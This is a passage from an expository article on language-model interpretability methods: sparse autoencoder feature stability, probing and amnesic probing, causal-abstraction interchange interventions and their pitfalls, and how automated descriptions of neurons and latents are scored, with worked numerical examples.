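A second response is to give the dictionary several levels of detail. In a Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, a small group of latents has to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on. The small group has too few latents to represent every kind of complaint separately, so training favors a general complaint latent. Plascencia reports that Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that this reduces absorption on synthetic data with broad and narrow features. A related design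 increased the share of stable latents in GPT-2 from 52% to 72%, with slightly worse reconstruction. If broad and narrow features can coexist, the dictionary can include both "service" and "slow service", which resolves some disputes over which is the right feature.

Some proofs also show that SAEs recover the true features under certain conditions. Dorrell cites one by Cui and colleagues (2026), which assumes that features are extremely rare and that no two feature directions point even partly the same way. A space with d dimensions can hold at most 2d such directions, while superposition is supposed to allow far more, so this proof probably doesn't cover the models that people want to interpret.

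### A theory of atomic features

The strongest recent case for a unique set comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model's representation of a text x is a sum

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where each a is a direction, each z is the strength of a feature, and at most K of the M strengths are above zero for any one text. They also assume that the directions are different enough for the strengths to be recoverable from f(x), and that every combination of K features occurs, with widely varying strengths. The features in this sum are the atomic features.

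Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can reproduce every representation exactly with fewer than K features per text. A dictionary with fewer than M entries needs at least 2K features for some texts. For example, if the atomic dictionary has 10,000 features and never needs more than 50 at once, a dictionary with 9,999 will need at least 100 for some text. Any dictionary that matches the atomic one in both size and maximum features per text must have the same features, though possibly in a different order.

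The theorem depends heavily on the assumption about combinations. We could describe the eggs and cubes with the features "blue", "red", "egg" and "cube", two at a time, or with one feature for each kind of object, one at a time. The theorem doesn't exclude the second list, because no picture shows an object that is both blue and red. Language has many features that exclude or imply each other. Peng and colleagues prove a separate result for families in which a broad feature always accompanies its narrower ones. In those families, the theory determines which texts have each common feature, but no longer the exact directions.

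An SAE is usually too small to include every atomic feature. A further theorem implies that a good SAE with suitable sparsity should still recover the most common atomic features, and that larger SAEs should recover more. Peng and colleagues tested three predictions of this theory on two models that embed whole texts, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

They first predicted that many latents in a small SAE would persist in all larger ones. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match, at a cosine of 0.7, in all five larger sizes. They also predicted that SAEs trained on different collections of text would share latents, and between 26% and 59% of the directions matched. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, at most 15% matched.

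The third and most surprising prediction is that if a broad feature disappears as the dictionary grows, it should return when the dictionary grows further. One test used words that begin with "a". In the smallest SAE, a single latent activated on 88% of the words beginning with "ap". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" activated on only 34% of them, because a separate latent represented "ap". With 131,072 latents, a latent for "a" activated on 93% of them, even though the SAE also had a latent for "ap". The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest, so overly strict sparsity seems to have caused it.

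These results count against the view that SAE latents just become narrower as dictionaries grow. They are weaker evidence for a complete and unique set of features, because many latents would also persist if any SAE could easily find a core of common features and the rest depended on the method. At the largest size, only about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents (8%) in one embedding model's SAE had activation patterns that closely matched those of latents in the other's. The theory of a complete and unique set also still needs testing on the activations inside language models, where most of the evidence for instability comes from.

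### What would settle the question

A convincing case that a model has one correct set of features would require agreement between dictionaries of different designs and sizes, not just between similar SAEs. If each has well-chosen sparsity, their features should converge as the dictionaries grow, with cosine similarities close to 1. The agreement should also depend on what the language model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues tested a version of GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, although many of the remaining latents still received plausible descriptions. Finally, the shared features should predict the effects of interventions on unfamiliar texts better than other feature lists of similar length.

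The claim that a model has one correct set of features would be hard to defend if two quite different dictionaries were equally short and accurate and predicted new interventions equally well. The long debate over how networks perform modular addition suggests that this could happen even in a small network.

Even a unique set of features might not contain the ones people ask about. "Service" could correspond to hundreds of atomic features, some about waiters and others about queues, and a restaurant owner would have to decide which ones count. Under the theory of atomic features, a dictionary should also recover the most common features first. A restaurant inspector may care most about reviews that mention an ignored food allergy, but these are so rare that even a very large dictionary could lack a feature for them.

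## What finding a representation shows about the feature it was searched for

Suppose a restaurant owner decides which reviews count as complaints about service, and a researcher finds a direction in the model that tracks those decisions almost perfectly. This doesn't by itself show that the model uses the owner's definition, because some search methods would have found a direction for nearly any definition, and others can find one that the model doesn't use.

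### Reading a label from an activation

The simplest search uses a linear probe. The researcher records an activation x for each labelled review and chooses a list of weights w and a constant b so that

p(complaint) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

is close to 1 for complaints about service and close to 0 for other reviews. With w = (1, −0.5), b = 0 and x = (2, 1), the sum w·x + b is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on reviews it wasn't trained on.

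High accuracy is weak evidence, because a probe may learn the task itself. Activations have thousands of entries, which is enough to tell most words apart, so a probe for nouns could simply memorise which words are nouns. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed a check called a control task. The researcher gives each word a random label, so that "soup" might always be 1 and "waiter" always 0, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. The probe can succeed only by memorising words, since the labels follow no pattern. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

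selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

Suppose a linear probe identifies nouns with 92% accuracy and predicts random labels with 62% accuracy, while a probe with several layers scores 94% and 90%. The second probe is more accurate on nouns, but that accuracy could come mostly from memorisation, because its selectivity (the difference between its two scores) is 4 points, compared with 30 for the linear probe.

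Even a selective probe shows only that the information is there and easy to read. Joshi and colleagues point out that a probe can predict from one layer whether a model will refuse a request even if that layer doesn't compute the refusal. An earlier layer might represent something else that affects both that layer's activation and the answer.

### Removing the information

To find out whether the model uses the information, the researcher can delete it and see if the ratings change. If w has length 1, the edited activation is

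x′ = x − (w·x)w

With w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (1, −2), w·x is −1 and x′ is (1.6, −1.2), which has no component along w. A second probe may still predict the label from another direction, so the researcher removes that direction too and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing. Elazar and colleagues (2021) called this amnesic probing.

If the star ratings barely change, the model probably wasn't using the information at that layer, although it may have another copy elsewhere. If they change more than they do after the researcher deletes the same number of random directions, something in the deleted directions affected the ratings. That may have been information about the food rather than the service, since restaurants with good service often have good food.

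### Swapping the service between two reviews

Causal abstraction tests a prediction about how a model's output will change, whereas deleting a direction tests only whether it changes. The researcher writes a small high-level model of how the ratings might arise, matches each of its variables to a part of the network, and checks whether changing the part has the same effect as changing the variable. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the theory, presents it as a protection against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

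For the restaurant, the high-level model could be

stars = 3 + food + service

where food and service are each −1, 0 or 1. "The soup was excellent but we waited an hour" has food = 1 and service = −1, which gives three stars. "The soup was cold but the waiter was wonderful" has food = −1 and service = 1, which also gives three. If the first review keeps its own food value but takes its service value from the second, the formula predicts five stars.

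The researcher then makes the same change inside the network. Suppose the activations for the two reviews at some layer are (1, −2) and (−1, 2), and the candidate direction for service is (0.6, 0.8). The first activation extends −1 along this direction and the second extends 1. To swap only the service, the researcher adds the difference to the first activation:

(1, −2) + (1 − (−1)) × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, −0.4)

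The rest of the network then runs from the new activation. If the network predicts five stars, the swap worked as expected. In *CEBaB*, crowdworkers rewrote the review to change what it said about the service, whereas here the text stays the same.

This pair makes a good test because the network predicts three stars for both reviews. If the researcher copied the whole activation, the information about bad food would be copied along with the information about good service, and the network would still predict three. A third review, "The pasta was bland and nobody took our order," describes service as bad as in the first, so copying its service value into the first review should leave the rating at three. If the rating falls, the direction probably carries some information about food too.

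The score is the share of swaps that work as predicted:

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps where the network's output matches the high-level model's / all swaps

If 78 of 100 swaps match, the accuracy is 78%. Whether that is good depends on how many swaps should have changed the rating. If half should have left the rating unchanged, a direction with no effect would score 50%.

A high score also doesn't always show where the variables are. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between two models under corresponding interventions does not necessarily show where the larger model represents each of the smaller model's variables. To locate the variables, the researcher has to assign each one a separate part of the network.

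### Learning where to make the swap

Nobody knows in advance which direction to use. A method called distributed alignment search starts with random directions at right angles to one another and adjusts them until the swaps work, leaving the language model's own weights unchanged. For each pair of inputs, it minimises

loss = −log p(output predicted by the high-level model, after the swap)

If the network gives five stars a probability of 0.1 after the first attempted swaps and 0.8 after training, the loss for that pair falls from 2.3 to 0.2.

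Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe an early success with a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs yes if both pairs match, such as two diamonds and two smiling faces, or if neither does. A natural algorithm for this task first checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers. Researchers couldn't find groups of neurons that held the two intermediate answers, but they found these answers after rotating the space of activations.

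A common test on language models is whether a method can separate the facts a model has learned about a city. In the example in *SAEBench* (2025), the researcher copies part of the activation for Tokyo into the activation for Paris. The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. One score measures whether the intended fact changes, another measures whether the other facts stay the same, and the final score is their average.

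*RAVEL* (2024), the benchmark that introduced this test, found that methods trained on such swaps did best. The best of these changed a subspace with only 4% as many dimensions as the full activation. Principal component analysis and SAEs, which don't use labels, scored lowest. All five label-based methods had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. These methods were trained in different ways, so their shared difficulty may mean that the model itself partly combines these facts.

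*MIB* uses some of the same city questions, along with multiple-choice questions and the carry in addition. Some of the multiple-choice questions are about the colour of an object and have four options. The proposed algorithm for answering these finds the position of the right option, then looks up its letter. Swaps can distinguish the position from the letter. Suppose the right answer is third among options A to D in one prompt, and first among options W to Z in another. If the researcher has located the position, a swap from the second prompt into the first should change the answer from C to A. If the researcher has located the letter, the answer should change to W.

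The table below shows each method's accuracy, in per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B at the layer where that method did best. The last row comes from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on an open competition that used the same benchmark.

| What the researchers swap | Position of answer | Continent | Country | Language | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
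| Directions from alignment search | 91 | 83 | 64 | 70 | 65 |
| Selected entries of the activation | 73 | 80 | 59 | 64 | 58 |
| Selected SAE latents | 65 | 72 | 57 | 57 | 55 |
| The whole activation | 68 | 62 | 53 | 57 | 45 |
| Alignment search with a non-linear step | 94 | 89 | 78 | 79 | not tested |

Alignment search beat the entries and latents on every variable, as one would expect from a method that learns its directions from the variable's definition. That advantage is reasonable when the question is whether an already named variable is present. The SAE latents did no better than the activation's own entries, but *From Directions to Regions* (2026) suggests that not all methods that learn without labels are this limited. Its method, which describes activations using their local geometry, outperformed the other unsupervised methods and was often competitive with the supervised ones.

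Some of the percentages are less impressive than they look, because an edit that did nothing would still be right some of the time. About half the city swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so such an edit would score around 50%, not far below the 64% for country. On addition, it would score roughly 25%. The organisers found only weak evidence of a carry variable in Llama and none in Gemma 2, and they suggest that these models may not have one. A model can add correctly without using a carry, even though people can easily tell which sums have one.

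The last row is the hardest to interpret. The competition entry added non-linear functions to the search, which raised the result for country from 64% to 78%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough search may find features that the model doesn't have. A simpler, less flexible version did about as well, which is somewhat reassuring, but they still want more controls.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

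In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) consider a search that can use any reversible function, rather than just a rotation, to translate activations into the variables of a high-level model. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task using such a function.

The theorem's main assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. Each activation therefore identifies its review, so an unrestricted function can act as a lookup table. It matches the activation to its review, writes the service value in one place and stores the rest elsewhere. After the swap, it looks up an activation that makes the network give the required rating. Such an activation always exists because the theorem also assumes that every output has an activation that produces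 it. The table would work just as well for a strange algorithm that first counted the letters in the review. So with no limit on the function, a perfect score is no evidence that service was the right variable to look for.

The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. One task was to name the person who receives something, as in the earlier sentence about Mary and John. The high-level variable was whether the two names keep the same order when they appear again. A 410-million-parameter language model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. With an eight-layer non-linear function, the swaps worked almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. They also worked on untrained versions of much smaller models that never learn the task.

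An untrained network is useful for the same reason as a control task: if the search succeeds on it, the structure must come from the search. Linear functions did better by this standard, because their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

The choice of function can also change which layers appear to represent a variable. In the network that compares pairs of objects, linear functions worked much less well in the third layer, suggesting that the intermediate answers were harder to find there. This drop disappeared with non-linear functions.

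The powerful functions worked on new sentences built from familiar names, but they failed on sentences with names that weren't in their training data.

### What justifies a restriction

One reply is to allow only simple functions, which requires explaining why simple functions are the right ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues say their results incline them towards linear representations, but that they can't formalize this intuition. Researchers had the same trouble with probes. They tried remedies such as control tasks and complexity penalties, but never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

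Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They grant that even a contrived function gives the researcher real control over the network, and that the network implements the algorithm in this minimal sense. But they don't think every such match is a good explanation. People usually want an explanation to predict what the system will do on inputs they haven't tested, so a restriction is justified if the matches it allows keep working on new inputs.

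They illustrate this with a child who can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she does this by deciding whether each pair matches and then comparing the answers, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she can't, the original explanation was too broad. Similarly, a direction for service found in reviews of restaurants with waiters should also work on hotel reviews, whereas a lookup table built from the restaurant reviews would have no entry for a hotel.

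There is some evidence that linear functions meet this standard. Variables located with linear functions have helped predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, for example when prices were in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Later layers can also read linearly stored information easily, so a network might plausibly store information it will need in this way. Researchers do not appear to have shown that any variable in a pretrained language model is stored non-linearly and used in that form, although small networks trained on artificial tasks do have some variables like this.

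This seems a better justification than a general preference for simplicity because a researcher can check it. It also means a restriction that suits one model or task may be wrong for another.

### A carry the model doesn't seem to use

Linear functions can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a linear function to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb is singular or plural, although English has no such rule and the model doesn't follow one.

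For example, suppose the first number in an activation is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", and the second controls the verb, with "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones. Both subjects are singular, so their activations are (−3, −1) and (3, −1). Swapping along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) replaces the component of "the man" in that direction, −2.8, with that of "the woman", 1.4. This turns (−3, −1) into (0, 2) and changes the verb to "are", even though the model keeps the two numbers separate.

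This case is harmless because nobody would believe in a gender rule for English verbs. The carry is more worrying because a sensible researcher would look for it. Rotations had given weak results on the carry in Llama-3.1-8B. When the team allowed one extra linear step in just two dimensions, the swaps worked much better, and someone who looked only at the score would have concluded that the team had found the carry.

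The team then deleted both dimensions. Llama's accuracy on two-digit sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. Models sometimes compensate for a deletion, so the small drop isn't conclusive. But the team could also use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry shouldn't do.

Ronge and colleagues take their two-part test for representing a concept from Freiesleben (2026), who illustrates it with addition. If part of a network represents addition, removing that part should leave the network unable to do sums it could do before. The two dimensions in Llama pass the swap test but fail this requirement, so deletion is worth doing even after a successful swap.

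Sutter, Yao and colleagues also mapped what the model did after they moved activations to different points in the two dimensions. Sums with a carry and sums without one were separated along one diagonal, but moving along the other diagonal changed the answer. By comparison, for a genuine feature, the agreement between a plural subject and its verb, sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region where the model chose plural verbs. A swap can join the input side of one feature, which determines which texts have it, to the output side of another, which determines that feature's effect.

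### When a failed search corrects the definition

A failed search can also be informative. Li and colleagues could read the position of the discs from the Othello model's activations with non-linear probes, but linear probes did much worse, so the model appeared to represent the board non-linearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by whether it was black or white. Linear probes could predict these labels well, and adding the corresponding directions to the model's activations could change its predicted moves. Geiger and colleagues mention this work as qualifying the earlier claim that the representation was non-linear.

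The original labels were difficult for a linear probe because they combine two facts:

| Player to move | Disc belongs to | Colour of disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | Black |
| Black | Opponent | White |
| White | Player to move | White |
| White | Opponent | Black |

If we write "black" and "player to move" as 1 and their opposites as −1, the third column is the product of the first two. A linear probe can add these numbers with different weights but can't multiply them, so it can get at most three of the four rows right. A non-linear probe can multiply them, so it succeeded even with the less suitable labels, and its success didn't reveal the problem with them.

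This is a practical reason to start with simple probes. When one fails, the feature may be missing, the model may store it non-linearly, or the researcher's definition may not match what the model represents. A more powerful probe will often hide that mismatch. The Othello researchers still had to think of the new labels themselves, and they had a complete and undisputed record of the board to work from, which nobody has for restaurant service.

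### Truth, plausibility and common belief

Truth seems easier to define than service, at least for simple facts. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear direction separates true statements from false ones in the language models they studied. But the direction a probe finds depends on which statements the researcher collects.

| Statement | True? | Widely believed? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
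| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | No | By many people |
| Some metals float on water | Yes | By fewer people |

If a dataset contains only the first two kinds of statement, its labels for truth and for common belief are identical, and we can't tell from it which one a probe has learned. If statements like the last two make up 5% of the test, a perfect detector of common belief will be 95% accurate on truth. Plausibility causes the same problem, because a true sentence often ends in the word a reader expects. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained probes on text labelled by how likely its ending was, and these were much worse at separating true statements from false ones. This is good evidence that plausibility isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out common belief.

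Recent work on other features suggests that a better search method can't make up for such labels. Joshi and colleagues (2026) discuss a kind of SAE, trained on pairs of texts, that provably recovers the concepts that vary between them. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it will recover only a mixture of the two. The same should apply to truth and common belief. Swaps don't necessarily help either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also tried to control a sentence's sentiment through whether it was about food or entertainment, and they present this as a further parasitic case. Swaps along a direction for common belief might make a model call a statement true in much the same way.

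The researcher also has to decide whether to look for what is true or what the model treats as true. If the model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a direction for what it treats as true should be active on that false statement. Geiger and colleagues require that a representation carry information about a property, that the system use this information, and that the representation can sometimes be wrong. By the last requirement, a probe that agrees with an encyclopedia even where the model gives wrong answers probably isn't tracking what the model treats as true. The researcher should therefore take statements on which the model and a reference work disagree, label them once from each source, and see which labels the probe matches.

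### Labels guide the search, and the search tests the labels

Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a search can separate food from service only if the researcher supplies reviews where one is good and the other bad. The choice of features and examples therefore limits what a search can discover.

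The results can also give a reason to change the definition. Suppose 22 of the 100 swaps fail, and 15 of those involve food that a courier delivered late. The owner had counted late delivery as bad service, but the model may treat it separately. The researcher could add delivery as a third variable and run the swaps again. The new definition will probably do somewhat better on the old reviews, because the researcher based it on them. If it is better, it should also do better on reviews that nobody has looked at yet, and the same search should fail on an untrained network.

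A poor result isn't always a reason to change the feature's definition, though. Suppose a model that screens job applicants has no clean direction for gender, but has one for a mixture of hobbies, first names and career breaks. The mixture may predict the model's decisions better than gender does, but an employer who asked about gender still needs an answer about gender.

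## How descriptions of internal units are written and scored

A neuron or SAE latent has no name until someone describes it, unlike a feature such as gender, which an employer can name before asking whether a screening model responds to it. People rely on the description when they later search for the unit, group it with others or remove it. A person can describe a few hundred units by hand, but for a dictionary with a million latents, researchers have one language model write the descriptions and another test them.

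### From activating texts to a phrase

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, and most later work follows the same steps. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) give a typical version for SAE latents in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run 10 million tokens of web text through the model, record where each latent is active, and pick 40 passages of 32 tokens for each latent. They give these passages to an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. The explainer then writes a phrase describing what the passages have in common. A million descriptions would cost about $200.

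The choice of text affects which latents can be described. A latent that never activates can't get a description, and one that activates only a few times gets a description based on very little evidence. One SAE dictionary for Gemma 2 9B had 131,000 latents, and 15% of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. In a sample closer to the SAE's training text, only 1% were never active.

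The researcher then has to choose which passages to show the explainer. Suppose a latent is most active on angry reviews about waiting an hour for food, and less active on complaints about slow checkouts and delayed trains. An explainer given only the strongest examples might write "hour-long waits for food", which is specific but wrong for most of the texts that activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues found that sampling evenly from every level of activation strength can produce descriptions too broad to be useful. Descriptions based on a random sample from a wide set of activating passages covered more of a latent's behaviour, but sometimes fitted the strongest examples less well. Short passages also don't show patterns that a latent tracks over several pages.

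### Testing "mentions waiting" on 100 reviews

Suppose the explainer describes a latent as "mentions waiting". A researcher collects 100 new reviews, asks someone who hasn't seen the activations to mark the ones that mention waiting, and compares the marks with the latent's activations on those reviews.

| | Latent active | Latent inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review mentions waiting | 16 | 4 | 20 |
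| Review doesn't mention waiting | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the reviews fitting the description on which the latent is active. Recall is the share of the activating reviews that the description covers. The F1 score combines them:

precision = 16/20 = 0.80

recall = 16/24 = 0.67

F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67) = 0.73

The description is correct for 88 of the 100 reviews, but a description that fitted no reviews would still be correct for 76.

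The errors are more useful than the score. Perhaps the four reviews that didn't activate the unit describe people happily waiting for a friend, and the eight that the description missed include "our server vanished" and "we never got the bill". "Complains about slow service" would then fit better, though any revised description needs testing on new reviews.

### Scores from a model judge

In the original version of the simulation test, Bills and colleagues scored a description by the correlation between the activations that a judge model predicts from it, p, and the actual ones, a:

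r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

The sums run over every token in the test passages, and ā and p̄ are averages. Suppose the activations on "We waited an hour" are 0, 8, 0 and 4, and the model predicts 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.87, even though the model predicted 0 for "hour". Doubling every prediction would leave the score unchanged, because correlation measures how closely the two patterns match, regardless of size.

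Simulation is expensive, so Paulo and colleagues introduced cheaper tests that ask for yes-or-no answers. In detection, which Goodfire later used on its neurons, the judge decides whether each passage should activate the latent. A common way to score the answers is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating texts accepted + share of other texts rejected)

For the reviews this is ½ × (16/24 + 72/76) = 0.81. Accepting everything, or nothing, would score 0.5.

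In fuzzing, the researcher marks some tokens in each passage, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Suppose a latent is active on "hour" only in complaints, but its description is "the word 'hour'". The description could score well on fuzzing because it picks out the right token, but it would score worse on detection because many passages contain "hour" without being complaints. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest using both tests.

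None of these tests shows what a latent does to the output. Intervention scoring does. The researcher has the model continue a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the latent changed, and a second model estimates how probable the description is given each continuation:

score = average of [log p(description | text with the intervention) − log p(description | ordinary text)]

If the probability rises from 0.005 to 0.02, that prompt contributes log 4, or about 1.4. A strong enough intervention can make a model repeat one word over and over, which is very easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only at equal strength, measured by how far they shift the model's predictions.

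### One neuron, several datasets

A description can fit every text in one large collection but fail on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that single neurons in BERT can seem to represent one simple concept when they represent something much more complex. In the study, people looked for properties shared by the sentences that activated a neuron. According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

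This happens partly because any dataset covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. BERT's activations also cluster by dataset, distinctly enough that a classifier could tell which dataset a sentence came from. Sentences close together in activation space tend to be alike. The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly might therefore all be about waiting in a set of restaurant reviews, while those that most strongly activate the same neuron in a set of letters to a railway company might all be about refunds. Someone who had only the reviews would describe the neuron as "waiting" and find nothing to contradict that description.

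The illusion affects other directions too, so replacing neurons with latents doesn't automatically remove it. However, the same study found some directions in BERT that kept their meaning across datasets. Checking a description on a second, quite different dataset is an easy precaution.

### False positives, false negatives and causes

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the best of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8 on simulation, which is about 0.6% of the total. (In their survey, Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, put the number at 1,000 of 307,200.)

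For each description, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted the description. Even for the descriptions that looked best, average precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50, meaning that the neuron was inactive in about a third of the cases the description covered, and the description missed half of the cases in which the neuron was active. Randomly assigned descriptions had an F1 score of zero, so GPT-4's descriptions had clearly picked up something real. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday".

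How could such descriptions score above 0.8? Huang and colleagues give an example. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation test used five passages with strong activations and five random ones. If 1% of passages in the corpus contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

So about 95% of the time, the test contains nothing that could expose the mistake. Deliberately including "2001" exposes it every time. Among these 300 neurons, the simulation score was barely correlated with F1 (−0.1), although the researchers had excluded every neuron with a simulation score below 0.8.

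Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affect the model's output as their descriptions suggest. For example, given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. If a neuron represents the year, copying its value from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They tried similar tasks for numbers, verbs, times and places, which cover 27% of the descriptions. They found no task in which copying a single neuron's value changed the answer as expected.

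This is a demanding test. A neuron that responds equally to every year would fit the description "years" perfectly, but its value would be the same for 2000 and 2023, so copying it would change nothing. In a second, fairer comparison, the team ranked neurons by how well GPT-4's descriptions matched the concept, then swapped more and more of them at once. On most tasks, this worked no better than choosing neurons at random. Choosing the neurons whose activations best tracked the relevant words worked far better, and in the first layer the top 20% of neurons ranked this way accounted for 80% of the effect.

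### "X, specifically Y"

Some descriptions make predictions too vague to be judged right or wrong. Huang and colleagues give the example "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which might mean that the neuron is active only on full stops, or on all sentence-ending punctuation but most often on full stops. Over 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could include mozzarella, lasagne or all of Italian cooking.

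A description's score can depend on how broadly it is read. Suppose the description is "complaints about service, specifically waiting". Of 100 reviews, 20 complain about waiting and another 30 complain about service in other ways. The latent is active on only 18 reviews, all of them about waiting. That is 90% of the matching reviews if the description covers only waiting, but 36% if it covers all complaints about service.

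| Reading | Reviews that fit | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only complaints about waiting | 20 | 18/20 = 0.90 | 18/18 = 1 |
| All complaints about service | 50 | 18/50 = 0.36 | 18/18 = 1 |

When a description is ambiguous, a judge model has to pick one reading, and nobody will know which one it picked. There is usually nobody to ask what a stored description was meant to say, whereas annotators who disagree about a borderline review can ask each other what they meant.

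Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their tests, so vagueness isn't the main reason for the low precision and recall in the GPT-4 study. They still doubt that ordinary language is the right medium for descriptions, and suggest that a programming language or another formal notation might be better. A compromise is to store a few near misses with each description. For example, "complaints about waiting, but not about rude staff" is hardly longer than the original and makes clear that complaints about rude staff don't count.

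### Good scores for an untrained model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so descriptions of its latents ought to score badly. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE and judged the descriptions by fuzzing.

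In many settings, the trained and random models scored about the same, especially the larger ones. The test could detect a complete lack of structure, because scores fell almost to chance in a control where the researchers gave each word, such as "soup", a new random list of numbers every time it appeared.

The control suggests that an SAE can learn a latent for "soup" even from a random network, because the network receives the same numbers each time "soup" appears in the input and its later activations preserve some of that regularity. "The word 'soup'" is then an accurate description of the latent. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random models.

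The descriptions of the random models' latents may well be correct, but it would be a mistake to treat a high average score as evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. Earlier work on a one-layer model did find a clear difference between trained and random weights, and Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in their smallest models. Anyone reporting such a score could run the same procedure on a copy of the model with random weights and report both numbers.

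### Passing without reading the description

A score should also depend on the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of latents and their descriptions. The software that builds these tests marks an average of 3.6 tokens per passage in passages that don't activate the latent and 1.9 in passages that do. For 500 latents from GPT-2, Chen applied a rule that counts the marks and ignores the description and the text. The rule is given the number of marks in the non-activating passages. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that had read the descriptions reached 0.838.

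Simulation tests had a similar flaw. Neuronpedia's passages for these latents are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of the passages that activate the latent, the strongest activation is on the middle token. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for all the others, without using the description, gives an average correlation of 0.73.

The judges may not have been relying on the marks. When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's score fell to chance, but the score of the one judge that Chen could rerun on the same model changed by only 0.001. Chen concludes that a score of 0.84 alone is poor evidence for a description when a rule that doesn't use the description can score 0.97, but doesn't claim that published comparisons between SAEs are wrong.

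Shuffling the descriptions is a simple check, like the control task for probes. On passages cut at random positions, a commercial judge called Jev averaged a correlation of 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given descriptions of other latents. The correlation of 0.331 is modest, but nearly all of it depends on having the right description.

Scores also vary with choices that have nothing to do with the latent. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed the text collection, the random draw of examples, the explainer model and the wording of the description, one at a time. For each change they calculated

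reliability = variation between latents / (variation between latents + variation within the same latent)

A reliability of 1 means that each latent always gets the same score, and anything under 0.5 counts as poor. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 and −0.05 | 0.18 and 0.07 | 0.35 and 0.16 |
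| Text collection | 0.03 and 0.16 | 0.15 and 0.41 | 0.08 and 0.02 |
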